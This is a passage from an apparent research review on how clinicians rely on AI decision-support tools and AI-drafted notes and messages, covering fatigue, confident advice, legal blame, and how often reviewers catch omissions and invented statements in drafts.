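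To avoid the problems with time of day, the researchers compared nurses who were taking calls during the same afternoon hours. Some were near the end of a morning shift and had worked 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls on average. Others had just started and had worked about half an hour and handled about four calls. The system assigned calls without regard to how long a nurse had been working, so both groups received similar patients. The researchers also compared calls taken just before and just after a break during busy periods.

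| Comparison | Odds of giving her usual rating (95% interval) | Urgency rating, in points |
|---|---|---|
| End of shift, compared with start | 7% higher (6% lower to 20% higher) | 0.07 higher |
| Before a break, compared with after | 9% lower (23% lower to 6% higher) | 0.06 lower |

None of these differences is large, and the two comparisons point in opposite directions. Andersson and colleagues report that in every test the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the effect they predicted.

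This figure overstates the strength of the evidence. It depends on how large an effect the researchers considered possible in advance, and they allowed for enormous ones, which makes a small effect look like none. A rough calculation suggests that if they had expected an effect of about a tenth of a point, the end-of-shift urgency ratings would have favoured an effect of fatigue over no effect by about three to one. The intervals are a better guide. They include a small effect, such as a nurse giving her usual rating 50% of the time when fresh and 54% at the end of a shift, but exclude the large changes found in some earlier studies. In one of those studies, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day clinic but only about 20% of the last.

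Time of day can be a misleading measure of fatigue. In the same Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m. This increase is consistent with decision fatigue, but people who ring in the evening may have different problems, and many local clinics are closed by then.

Andersson and colleagues had no data on how the nurses used their decision-support software during calls. Steady ratings therefore don't rule out a change in deference. A nurse who made her own judgments in the morning and followed the software by the afternoon might give nearly the same ratings throughout, provided the software's advice usually matched what she would have decided herself.

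### An emergency tool that doctors stopped opening

A 2026 evaluation in *Nature Medicine* recorded how doctors' use of an AI tool changed with hours on shift. The tool, SHAKED, combines several language models to advise doctors in a busy emergency department. The study followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and that each extra hour on shift lowered the odds of a doctor opening the tool by 28%.

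If a doctor opened the tool for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, and her odds of opening it fell by 28% every hour, she would open it for about 29% of patients after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but a backlog also builds up over a shift, and a doctor may need less advice about patients she has already assessed. Tiredness within a shift is even less likely to explain the fall over four weeks, because doctors rest between shifts. They may have lost interest once the tool was no longer new, or decided that it was not worth the time. They still used it, and their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

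Whatever the cause, the doctors did not rely on SHAKED more as the shift went on. Opening it took effort and they could work without it, so the easy choice was to leave it closed, whereas the easy choice with a prescription that software has already filled in is to accept it.

The decline looks like disuse, although strictly that term applies only if the tool was helpful. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but appropriate advice may only repeat what the doctor already knows. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and the 9-minute difference in consultation time could have been due to chance.

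None of these figures measures how carefully doctors checked the advice they opened. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time. Early in her shift, a doctor opens it for 60 of every 100 patients, sees three wrong answers and catches two. Late in the shift, she opens it for only 10 of every 100 and accepts every answer without checking. She now accepts a wrong answer for about one patient in 200, down from one in 100. Falling use can therefore reduce the harm from bad advice while making it harder to notice that doctors have stopped checking it.

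To find out whether doctors check advice less late in a shift, researchers would need to compare how often doctors who open wrong advice accept it early and late in the shift. They would also have to account for when doctors choose to open the tool, because a tired doctor who opens it only when she is stuck will have little knowledge of her own to check the advice against. The sample contains few inappropriate outputs from SHAKED, probably too few for this comparison.

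### Can AI make up for a tired clinician?

Software does not get tired, so its advice might be most useful late in the day. The earlier formula for the gain from a tool, *G* = *f* × (*a* − *h*), gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If tiredness lowers the clinician's own accuracy, *h*, by 10 percentage points, the gain rises by *f* × 10 points. The general practitioners in Goddard's experiment deferred to the tool at a rate, *f*, of about 0.37, so the tool would offset only about a third of the decline.

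Deferring more to the tool when tired would offset more of the lost accuracy. Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time, and tiredness lowers a doctor's own accuracy from 70% to 60%. If *f* stays at 0.37, her accuracy with the tool falls from about 74% to 67%. If she defers more when tired, so that *f* rises to 0.6, her accuracy falls only to 72%, because the tool is more accurate than she is.

The best evidence that AI can offset a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called polyps while slowly withdrawing a camera from the bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed two randomised trials with 1,780 patients at a hospital in Wuhan, China. They compared procedures that ended early in a morning or afternoon session with those that ended late.

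| Help the doctor received | Patients with an adenoma found, early | Patients with an adenoma found, late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Any AI system | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| AI that marks polyps | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| AI that monitors the examination | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

Without AI, doctors found adenomas in less than half as many patients late in a session as early in one, but with AI the number barely declined. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P of about .02).

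The two kinds of AI did not seem to work equally well. Doctors who had only the system that marks polyps still found fewer adenomas late in the session, by about 11 percentage points, although this could have been due to chance (P = .08). The decline disappeared with the system that monitors the examination, which warns doctors when they withdraw the camera too fast or may have skipped part of the bowel. That system prompts doctors to keep looking carefully, which may be what they most need when tired, and gives them no answer to defer to.

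The trials randomly assigned patients to AI, but not to early or late procedures. Late patients were less likely to be there for screening. Lu and colleagues adjusted for this, but other differences may remain. They also did not measure fatigue, so the decline could have come from doctors hurrying to finish before lunch.

Some hospitals may have no afternoon decline for AI to offset. Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, studied 795 patients at four Danish hospitals that alternated between two weeks with a polyp-marking system and two weeks without. Without AI, staff found adenomas in 46.7% of patients before noon and 46.3% after. With AI, the figures were 57.7% and 61.9%. The system helped at both times, and the larger afternoon gain could easily have been due to chance. However, noon is a crude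 dividing line, since someone who starts work at midday is fresh in the afternoon. A smaller study of two doctors, *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis* (2023), also found higher detection with AI in both the morning and the afternoon, but the increases were not significant.

Lu and colleagues also cite research in which radiologists missed more abnormalities and raised more false alarms later in the day. AI might help them too, but a tired radiologist who relies on it could find more of the cancers it marks and overlook more of those it misses, as the NHS readers did. Overall accuracy could stay level through the day while the mix of missed cancers changed. To detect this, researchers would need to count the cancers the AI marked separately from those it missed, both early and late in the shift.

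## Confident advice and acceptance as relief

The software recommended doxycycline for the woman with Lyme disease without any indication of uncertainty. The last premise in the argument from load to error is that such confident advice makes deference more likely, because a definite answer lets a tired or busy doctor stop working on the problem. This premise combines a claim about how advice sounds with a claim about why people accept it, and either could be true without the other.

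### Confidence, fluency and accuracy

A system's *stated confidence* is the probability it gives that its advice is right, such as "92% likely" next to a diagnosis. *Fluency* is how smooth and assured its language is, whether or not it gives a figure. The system's record of accuracy is how often it has been right in similar cases. The clinician also has some confidence in her own answer, and that confidence may change when she sees the advice.

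Confident wording helps a doctor judge advice only if the system sounds less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a language model is right 80% of the time, and sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A confident answer then has a 90% chance of being right. If the model instead sounds confident in 90% of its wrong answers, the chance is only 81%, so the doctor learns almost nothing from the wording.

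Language models may be closer to the second case. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations, and a 2025 study in which they rarely used words such as "possibly". Current models may do better than those in the 2023 study.

Few experiments have varied how certain the advice looks to clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, two of which displayed the AI's certainty. In one, the display improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but the clinicians did worse when it showed high certainty, which the reviewers think may be due to automation bias. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts.

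Two more studies in the review varied the style of the advice. Clinicians agreed more often with advice that told them what to do than with advice that neutrally described a finding, and assertive advice improved some of their attitudes towards the system. The premise depends on whether either style led clinicians to accept more *wrong* advice, which Jackson and colleagues do not report.

The evidence on fluency is thinner still. Sánchez, who last searched the literature in August 2026, calls it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias but found no study that tested this directly. No such test seems to have appeared since, though a very recent one would be easy to miss. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by giving clinicians the same correct and incorrect diagnoses in confident and hesitant prose of equal length, then comparing how often they accepted each version.

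Clinicians' own confidence has a better-documented effect, mostly protecting them from bad advice. In studies that Jackson and colleagues review, clinicians who were less sure of their first answer switched to the AI's more often, and more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice.

Confident clinicians also turn down good advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that dermatologists who were right at first kept their answer 86% of the time when the advice was wrong, but adopted correct advice in only 10% of the cases they had first got wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for early cancer in the gullet disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. The experts were more confident than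 the other doctors, whether or not the AI was right.

Advice can also raise a clinician's confidence. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists rated their confidence in their diagnoses 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale when the advice was labeled as coming from AI rather than from a human. For physicians in other specialties, the label made no clear difference.

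### Does accepting advice save effort?

The *relief hypothesis* is that clinicians accept advice because it lets them stop an effort they would like to end. If this is true, their measured effort should fall when they accept advice. They should also accept advice most often in the cases that demand the most effort, and accept wrong advice less often when it becomes easy to check.

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) provides some evidence on effort. In the study, 96 licensed physicians diagnosed ten written cases. After each diagnosis, the physician saw the answer and reasoning of GPT-5.2, a language model, and could revise her own answer if the two differed. Liu and Wu randomly assigned physicians to different rules about who was responsible for the result. Under the "dynamic" rule, physicians saw a reminder about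 responsibility when they and the AI disagreed.

| Rule about responsibility | Final diagnoses that were right | Gap between confidence and accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 59% | 15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% | 19 |
| Physician and AI developer equally responsible | 50% | 38 |
| Dynamic | 72% | 4 |

Physicians under the equal and dynamic rules agreed with the AI more, revised more of their diagnoses and reported lower cognitive load than the others, as the relief hypothesis predicts. However, they rated their load only once, after all ten cases, and sharing responsibility may feel easier regardless of the advice a person takes. Earlier evidence from medical students and pilots was also mixed on whether accepting help lowers load.

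Lower load was not associated with worse decisions either. Physicians under the equal and dynamic rules began with similar accuracy and revised about equally often, but final accuracy was 22 points higher under the dynamic rule. Physicians under that rule must have been better at choosing which advice to take.

### Acceptance in harder cases

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject a language model's advice on 21 short cases. The advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted half of the wrong advice and rejected 16% of the right advice. (This counts 50 missing answers as rejections.)

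Participants trusted the advice about half a point less, on a seven-point scale, on cases they found harder. This fits poorly with the relief hypothesis, but trust is not the same as acceptance. Participants also trusted wrong advice about three-quarters of a point less than right advice, yet they still accepted half of the wrong advice. This difference in trust seemed to shrink on harder cases, so participants may have been worse at recognising mistakes there. Lack of knowledge would explain that as well as a wish for relief would.

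Saved effort is also unlikely to explain why participants accepted so much wrong advice in this experiment. Accepting and rejecting each took one click, and participants who rejected the advice did not have to supply their own diagnosis.

Other results do not settle whether effort increases acceptance. Hurried pathologists relied more on their AI, as the hypothesis predicts, but the general practitioners in Goddard's experiment made no more commission errors on difficult cases than on easier ones. Emergency doctors who left SHAKED closed saved effort without accepting any advice.

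### When checking is easy

If effort is what stops clinicians from checking advice, easy checks should be the best protection against wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made checking very easy in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians working in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physicians saw a language model's answer and up to five passages it had cited from guidelines and a textbook, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They had to say whether each passage supported the model's answer before they could change their own.

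Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But physicians who thought a passage supported the model usually followed it, even when it was wrong.

| Physician's view of the passages | Adopted the model's right answer after a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer for the model's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the model | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported the model | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

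No passage can really have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues think physicians were often misled by passages that covered the right disease or drug but didn't settle the question. The experiment required the check, so these physicians had not skipped it to save effort.

The numbers are small, so the true rate at which physicians gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to support the model's answer could be anywhere from 47% to 83%. Chanda and colleagues did not control which passages looked supportive, and a physician who already doubted her answer may have been quicker to see support for the model's. They also had no comparison group without passages, which might have accepted even more wrong advice. The experiment therefore does not refute the relief hypothesis, but it shows that easy checks can fail for reasons other than effort.

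One reason may be that the evidence was not independent, since the same system had chosen both the passages and the answer. If a physician had searched the guidelines herself, she might have found the passage that contradicted the answer, but the citations let her skip that search, which is the laborious part of checking.

Explanations from AI have had similarly mixed results. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

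### Other reasons to accept advice

Clinicians might accept wrong advice for several reasons that have nothing to do with relief. Each reason leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Clinicians should accept most wrong advice when | They should accept less when |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from effort | A check is laborious | A check becomes easy |
| Reasonable trust | The tool has usually been right | They see it make mistakes |
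| Lack of knowledge | They could not judge the case alone | They learn the relevant facts |
| Anchoring | They see the advice before forming a view | They answer first |
| Fear of blame | Rejecting the advice would look bad later | They can defend a disagreement |

Reasonable trust probably explains much of the acceptance of automated advice in ordinary practice, where most advice is right. Vinas and colleagues suspect that the physicians in their experiments assumed the invented AI system had already been validated, as many clinicians would when a hospital introduces a new tool. Reasonable trust explains less of what Choudhury and colleagues found. Their participants accepted 66% of the advice, although it was right in only 10 of 21 cases and they were told after every case whether it had been right. They may have given too much weight to the first four recommendations, which were all correct.

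Two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review found that experts resist wrong advice better, which is consistent with lack of knowledge as an explanation for accepting it. Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the dermatology physicians who gave up right answers had chosen them unaided, although some may have been guessing.

The same result is hard to explain by anchoring, because those physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the model's. In general, though, answering first seems to make people harder to sway. In the non-clinical study *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, then saw advice. They were confident when they rejected wrong advice, but when they accepted good advice they were no more confident than when they made a mistake. The dermatologists who adopted so little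 of the AI's good advice had also answered first.

### Blame for disagreeing with AI

A doctor may also accept advice she doubts because rejecting it would look worse if the patient came to harm. Bettelheim (2026) reported on this risk in November in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, but the main study behind the article appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University led the experiment, which the university describes in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, each against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. The researchers randomly varied what jurors read about AI. In one lawsuit, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed.

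| What jurors read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| It also missed the bleeding, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleeding | 73% |

In the other lawsuit, over a missed lung cancer, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Telling jurors about the AI's error rate made them more lenient there too.

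The radiologist was wrong in every version of these lawsuits, and the AI was right whenever the two disagreed. The results therefore can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and harmed a patient with unnecessary treatment. But they do suggest that a radiologist worried about a lawsuit has a strong reason to act on whatever the AI marks, including false alarms. She has little reason to rely on the AI when it marks nothing, because jurors were only slightly more lenient when the AI had marked nothing either. She might also order another scan, and Bernstein fears that many radiologists will.

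Blame can also encourage checking. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment from the same research group, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had dismissed an AI's correct warning of bleeding in the brain. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if he had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. But an overloaded radiologist lacks time for a second reading.

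Jurors also seem to consider whether the AI's advice was conventional. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

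Participants rated how reasonable a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave an average of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. German physicians gave averages of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made no meaningful difference to the ratings in any of the three groups.

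A doctor who rejects standard advice also departs from standard care, so those ratings combine two possible faults. Comparing only doctors who gave the standard dose isolates the effect of disagreeing with the AI. Americans rated such a doctor 5.45 if the AI had agreed and 5.03 if it had recommended something else, a difference of about 0.4 points. Among German physicians, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

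All these experiments measured how other people judge doctors. For blame to explain deference, doctors must expect blame and change their decisions because of it. Some do expect it. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 3 of 20 interviewees worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI's recommendation. Physicians discussing AI in mental health care raised similar worries in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*.

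There is less evidence that the worry changes decisions. Physicians in Liu and Wu's study accepted less of the AI's advice when they bore full responsibility than when they shared it with the developer. Perhaps accepting advice protects a doctor only if somebody else takes part of the blame. But these physicians faced no real lawsuit, and claims are only beginning to appear. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

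### What trainees say about themselves

Clinicians' accounts suggest that the relief may come more from settling a doubt than from saving effort. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in south-west Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, most often to suggest possible diagnoses.

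Eleven said AI reduced their uncertainty, but only four said it sped up their decisions. Nine used it to confirm a judgement they had already made. One explained that a hospital doctor can call a senior colleague, but a doctor alone in a practice is more inclined to ask AI. Seven thought general practitioners were especially tempted to accept answers uncritically because they work alone and must cover such a broad field.

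Fourteen trainees insisted that the decision remained theirs. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." But seven saw a danger in answers that merely sounded plausible, and three of them acknowledged that AI had strongly influenced them, or could have, in a case of their own. Nine mentioned a false sense of security. Some had noticed that the AI sounded certain and that it admitted a mistake only when they challenged it.

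These interviews are the closest thing to evidence that fluent language affects clinicians, but they are weak evidence. People cannot report deference they did not notice, and trainees may not want to admit to it. The number who raised a point in an open interview also doesn't show how many would have agreed with it if asked.

If doctors accept advice because it relieves their doubt, a doctor might accept wrong advice even when checking it would take seconds, because she no longer feels the need. She should then be most likely to accept advice when she is unsure and has nobody to ask, whether or not she is busy. Twelve of the trainees said they compared AI answers with guidelines or other trusted sources, and nine relied on their own knowledge to spot mistakes. That knowledge is least likely to help with the unfamiliar problems that make them turn to AI.

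## Reviewing notes and messages drafted by AI

An AI-drafted visit note or reply to a patient contains many statements, whereas most of the advice described so far was a single answer, such as a drug, a diagnosis or a rating.

### How a draft differs from a recommendation

A doctor can check a recommendation by working out her own answer and comparing the two. This works less well with a draft, which can differ from what she would have written without being wrong. Two good doctors would describe the same visit in different words and pick out different details. To check a draft, she has to compare each statement with the chart, the patient's message or her memory of the conversation.

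Checking that each sentence in a draft is true won't reveal what the draft has left out. Suppose a patient mentions at the end of a visit that she has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets, and the draft omits the remark. The doctor will notice the gap only if she remembers the remark or already has in mind what the note should contain. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft notes from conversations, also warns that omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to find.

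Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested GPT-4, an older model, on summarizing 100 emergency visits. It left relevant clinical information out of 47% of the summaries, mostly from the patient's history and examination findings, and included invented information in 42%. Few of the errors were dangerous, and their average rating for potential harm was 0.57 out of 7.

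Later tools may invent less information. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* describes a pilot in which physicians rarely found invented information but still reported some omissions and inaccuracies. If models improve in this way, a larger share of the remaining errors will be omissions, which leave nothing in the draft for a reviewer to notice.

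Clinicians fill some gaps in AI-drafted notes. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors reviewing 248 drafted notes added about eight words for every one they deleted. They may have been adding things nobody had said aloud, such as examination findings. The word count doesn't show what they forgot to add.

### Discharge documents in a children's emergency department

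*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026, reports a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers counted the errors that clinicians caught and missed. They assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. Their analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

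| What clinicians did with the AI drafts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the draft before signing | 48 of 58 | 83% |
| Removed an unsupported addition | 18 of 22 | 82% |
| Corrected a wrongly expanded abbreviation | 6 of 22 | 27% |

An unsupported addition is a statement with no basis in the chart. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is a clinician's shorthand written out with the wrong meaning. For example, a doctor who has listened to a child's chest might write "BS normal", meaning breath sounds, and the model might expand this to "bowel sounds normal".

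A doctor who has just seen the child is likely to notice a symptom in the draft that the child never had. "Bowel sounds normal" is much easier to miss, because it is expected in a note of this kind and may even be true. To catch it, she would have to remember what the shorthand meant or look back at it. The difference between the two catch rates is unlikely to be due to chance, although several errors may have come from the same draft or the same doctor.

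Some clinicians may also have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it was harmless. Reviewers found no serious discrepancies in the 117 final records, and families in the two groups understood the discharge information about equally well. But only 58 records were drafted by AI, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as about 5%.

### Why the amount of editing is a poor measure

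A hospital that looked only at how many drafts clinicians edited would find this trial reassuring. But the same group of clinicians removed most of one kind of error and left most of the other. Measuring how well they checked requires knowing how many errors there were to find:

**catch rate = errors corrected / errors in the draft**

Reviewers caught these two kinds of error in 24 of 44 cases (55%). The share of drafts they edited, 83%, doesn't show how often they caught these errors.

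Suppose two doctors review the same 300-word note, which contains one wrong dose. One rewrites 60 words, or 20% of the note, in her own style but misses the dose. The other corrects only the dose. A third doctor, given a note with no errors, could compare every line with the chart and change nothing.

Real editing varies about as widely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words across 960 visit notes and left 15% of the notes untouched. One physician changed 2% of the words on average and another changed 69%. The first may have been careless, or may have read closely and found little to correct.

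Clinicians make many edits to AI-drafted notes for reasons other than correcting errors. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, they corrected apparent factual mistakes, but they also added specialist terms, reorganised notes and turned conversational language into professional prose. They often replaced definite statements about a diagnosis or cause with more cautious ones, so they noticed at least some of the drafts' overconfidence.

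Editing an AI draft can make it worse. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians produced 300 discharge notes by editing AI drafts. Independent physicians rated the edited notes slightly less complete than the unedited drafts (4.23 versus 4.34 out of 5). The edited notes were still better than those the physicians wrote without AI.

### Three minutes to edit

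Clinicians often review drafts in a hurry. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) set time limits to reflect this in a study of 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. A *hospital course* is the part of a discharge summary that explains what happened during the patient's stay. Ten residents read patients' records for ten minutes, then edited pairs of hospital courses in three minutes. A physician had written one of each pair and a language model the other, but the residents did not know which was which.

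Residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Their edits altered the meaning of the model's text about half as much as that of the physicians' text. Senior doctors who compared the edited pairs judged the model's versions to be more complete and about as concise and coherent, but to contain more confabulations (false or unsupported statements).

The lighter editing could mean that the model's versions were better to begin with, that the residents overlooked more errors in them, or both. Because the senior doctors compared only the edited versions, their ratings can't show how many false statements the residents had already removed.

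Trust in AI probably doesn't explain the remaining errors, since the residents didn't know which version came from the model, though some may have recognised its style. They may have missed the false statements because those statements read well. The residents always had three minutes, so the study also can't show whether they would have caught more with more time. In the experiments with time limits, time pressure increased acceptance of bad advice most when people saw the advice before giving their own answer, as people reviewing a draft usually do.

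### Replies to patients with planted errors

Drafted replies to patients are shorter than discharge summaries, and the patient's own message contains much of the information needed to check them. Even so, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area missed most of the errors in a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). They reviewed 18 AI drafts, four of which contained errors (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*). One draft misspelt a drug name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

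In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four faulty replies drafted by AI. At least 13 doctors missed each error. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 7 to 9 doctors (35% to 45%) sent the faulty reply without any edits, so for each draft at least four others must have edited the reply without correcting the error.

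The two most dangerous drafts were dangerous because of what they omitted. Only five doctors noticed that a draft had missed ketoacidosis, although the child had textbook signs of it. The draft's plausible reply about stomach viruses may have led the others to read the message with that explanation already in mind.

All the doctors had AI drafts, so it is unclear how many would have missed the same problems without them. More than one in five drafts contained errors, a higher rate than a clinic would knowingly tolerate. Even so, Biro and colleagues suspect that the correct drafts made doctors less vigilant.

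Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 80% said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. Part of that reduction must have come from having less to write, though some may have come from deferring to the drafts.

### Does editing take less time than writing?

Drafts are meant to save time, so their value depends on how long a proper review takes. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, measured time and quality in a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen physicians in the eye department each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients, either by hand or by editing AI drafts. Specialists rated the results and the unedited drafts without knowing which were which.

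| Average quality, out of 10 | Written by hand | AI draft, edited | AI draft, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 6.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

Editing improved the drafts considerably, and the edited documents scored higher than those written by hand, though for discharge summaries this difference was not significant in the main analysis. Editing took 59 seconds less than writing for a summary but 53 seconds more for a letter, a net saving of about 6 seconds per patient. Neither time difference was significant, and the intervals were wide enough to include either a useful saving or a real loss of time.

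Physicians always did the summary first, so those writing by hand had the patient's details fresh in their minds when they began the letter, while those with AI had another draft to check. The result may not apply to better tools, because the researchers used a small model chosen partly for its speed. The hospital's eye department had also helped develop the software, and only one specialist rated each document.

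Takayama and colleagues found two earlier studies in which editing a draft was faster than writing one, but neither measured the quality of the edited documents. The time saved could therefore have come partly from skipped checks.

The evidence on messages is just as mixed. Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reports that patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. Many clinicians felt the drafts eased their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

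The time a draft saves depends partly on its length. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), a researcher says physicians estimate that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Longer drafts are more likely to need heavy correction, and rewriting three-quarters of one may take longer than writing the message from scratch.

*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) reports a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of physicians' edits to AI-drafted messages and the time these took. Messages that interpreted clinical information took the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A physician can therefore spend a good deal of time editing drafts without checking any medical claims.

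Clinicians may also read drafts they don't use, because a draft appears whenever they begin a reply. Researchers quoted by TechTarget estimate that reading such a draft adds about 135% to the time spent on the message. Suppose a draft saves 25% of the time when a clinician uses it and adds 135% when she reads and rejects it. Drafts would then save time overall only if she used more than about 84% of them. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* describes an early pilot in which the adoption rate was 20% over five weeks. Clinicians who rarely use drafts probably learn to ignore them, which would reduce the loss.

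Reply times in that pilot did not change, but clinicians' ratings of task load fell from 61 to 47. Drafts can evidently make the work feel easier without making it faster. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) describes a study in which replies did become faster but clinicians did no less work after hours.

### AI scribes and workload

The strongest evidence of reduced workload is for ambient tools that draft visit notes, often called AI scribes. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes or to continue as usual. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, reports that task load fell by 39.9 points with one scribe and 31.7 with the other. The scale adds four ratings of up to 100 each, so the average drop per rating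 was about 10 points with the first scribe and 8 with the second.

These physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those with one may have rated their workload lower partly because they liked having it. Cheng (2026) reports mixed effects on documentation time in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, and both scribes continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies. The notes therefore still needed careful checking, even though the physicians felt less burdened.

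Larger studies have found modest time savings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Adopters cut their documentation time by 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours compared with non-adopters. The study was not randomised, so adopters may have differed from non-adopters in other ways.

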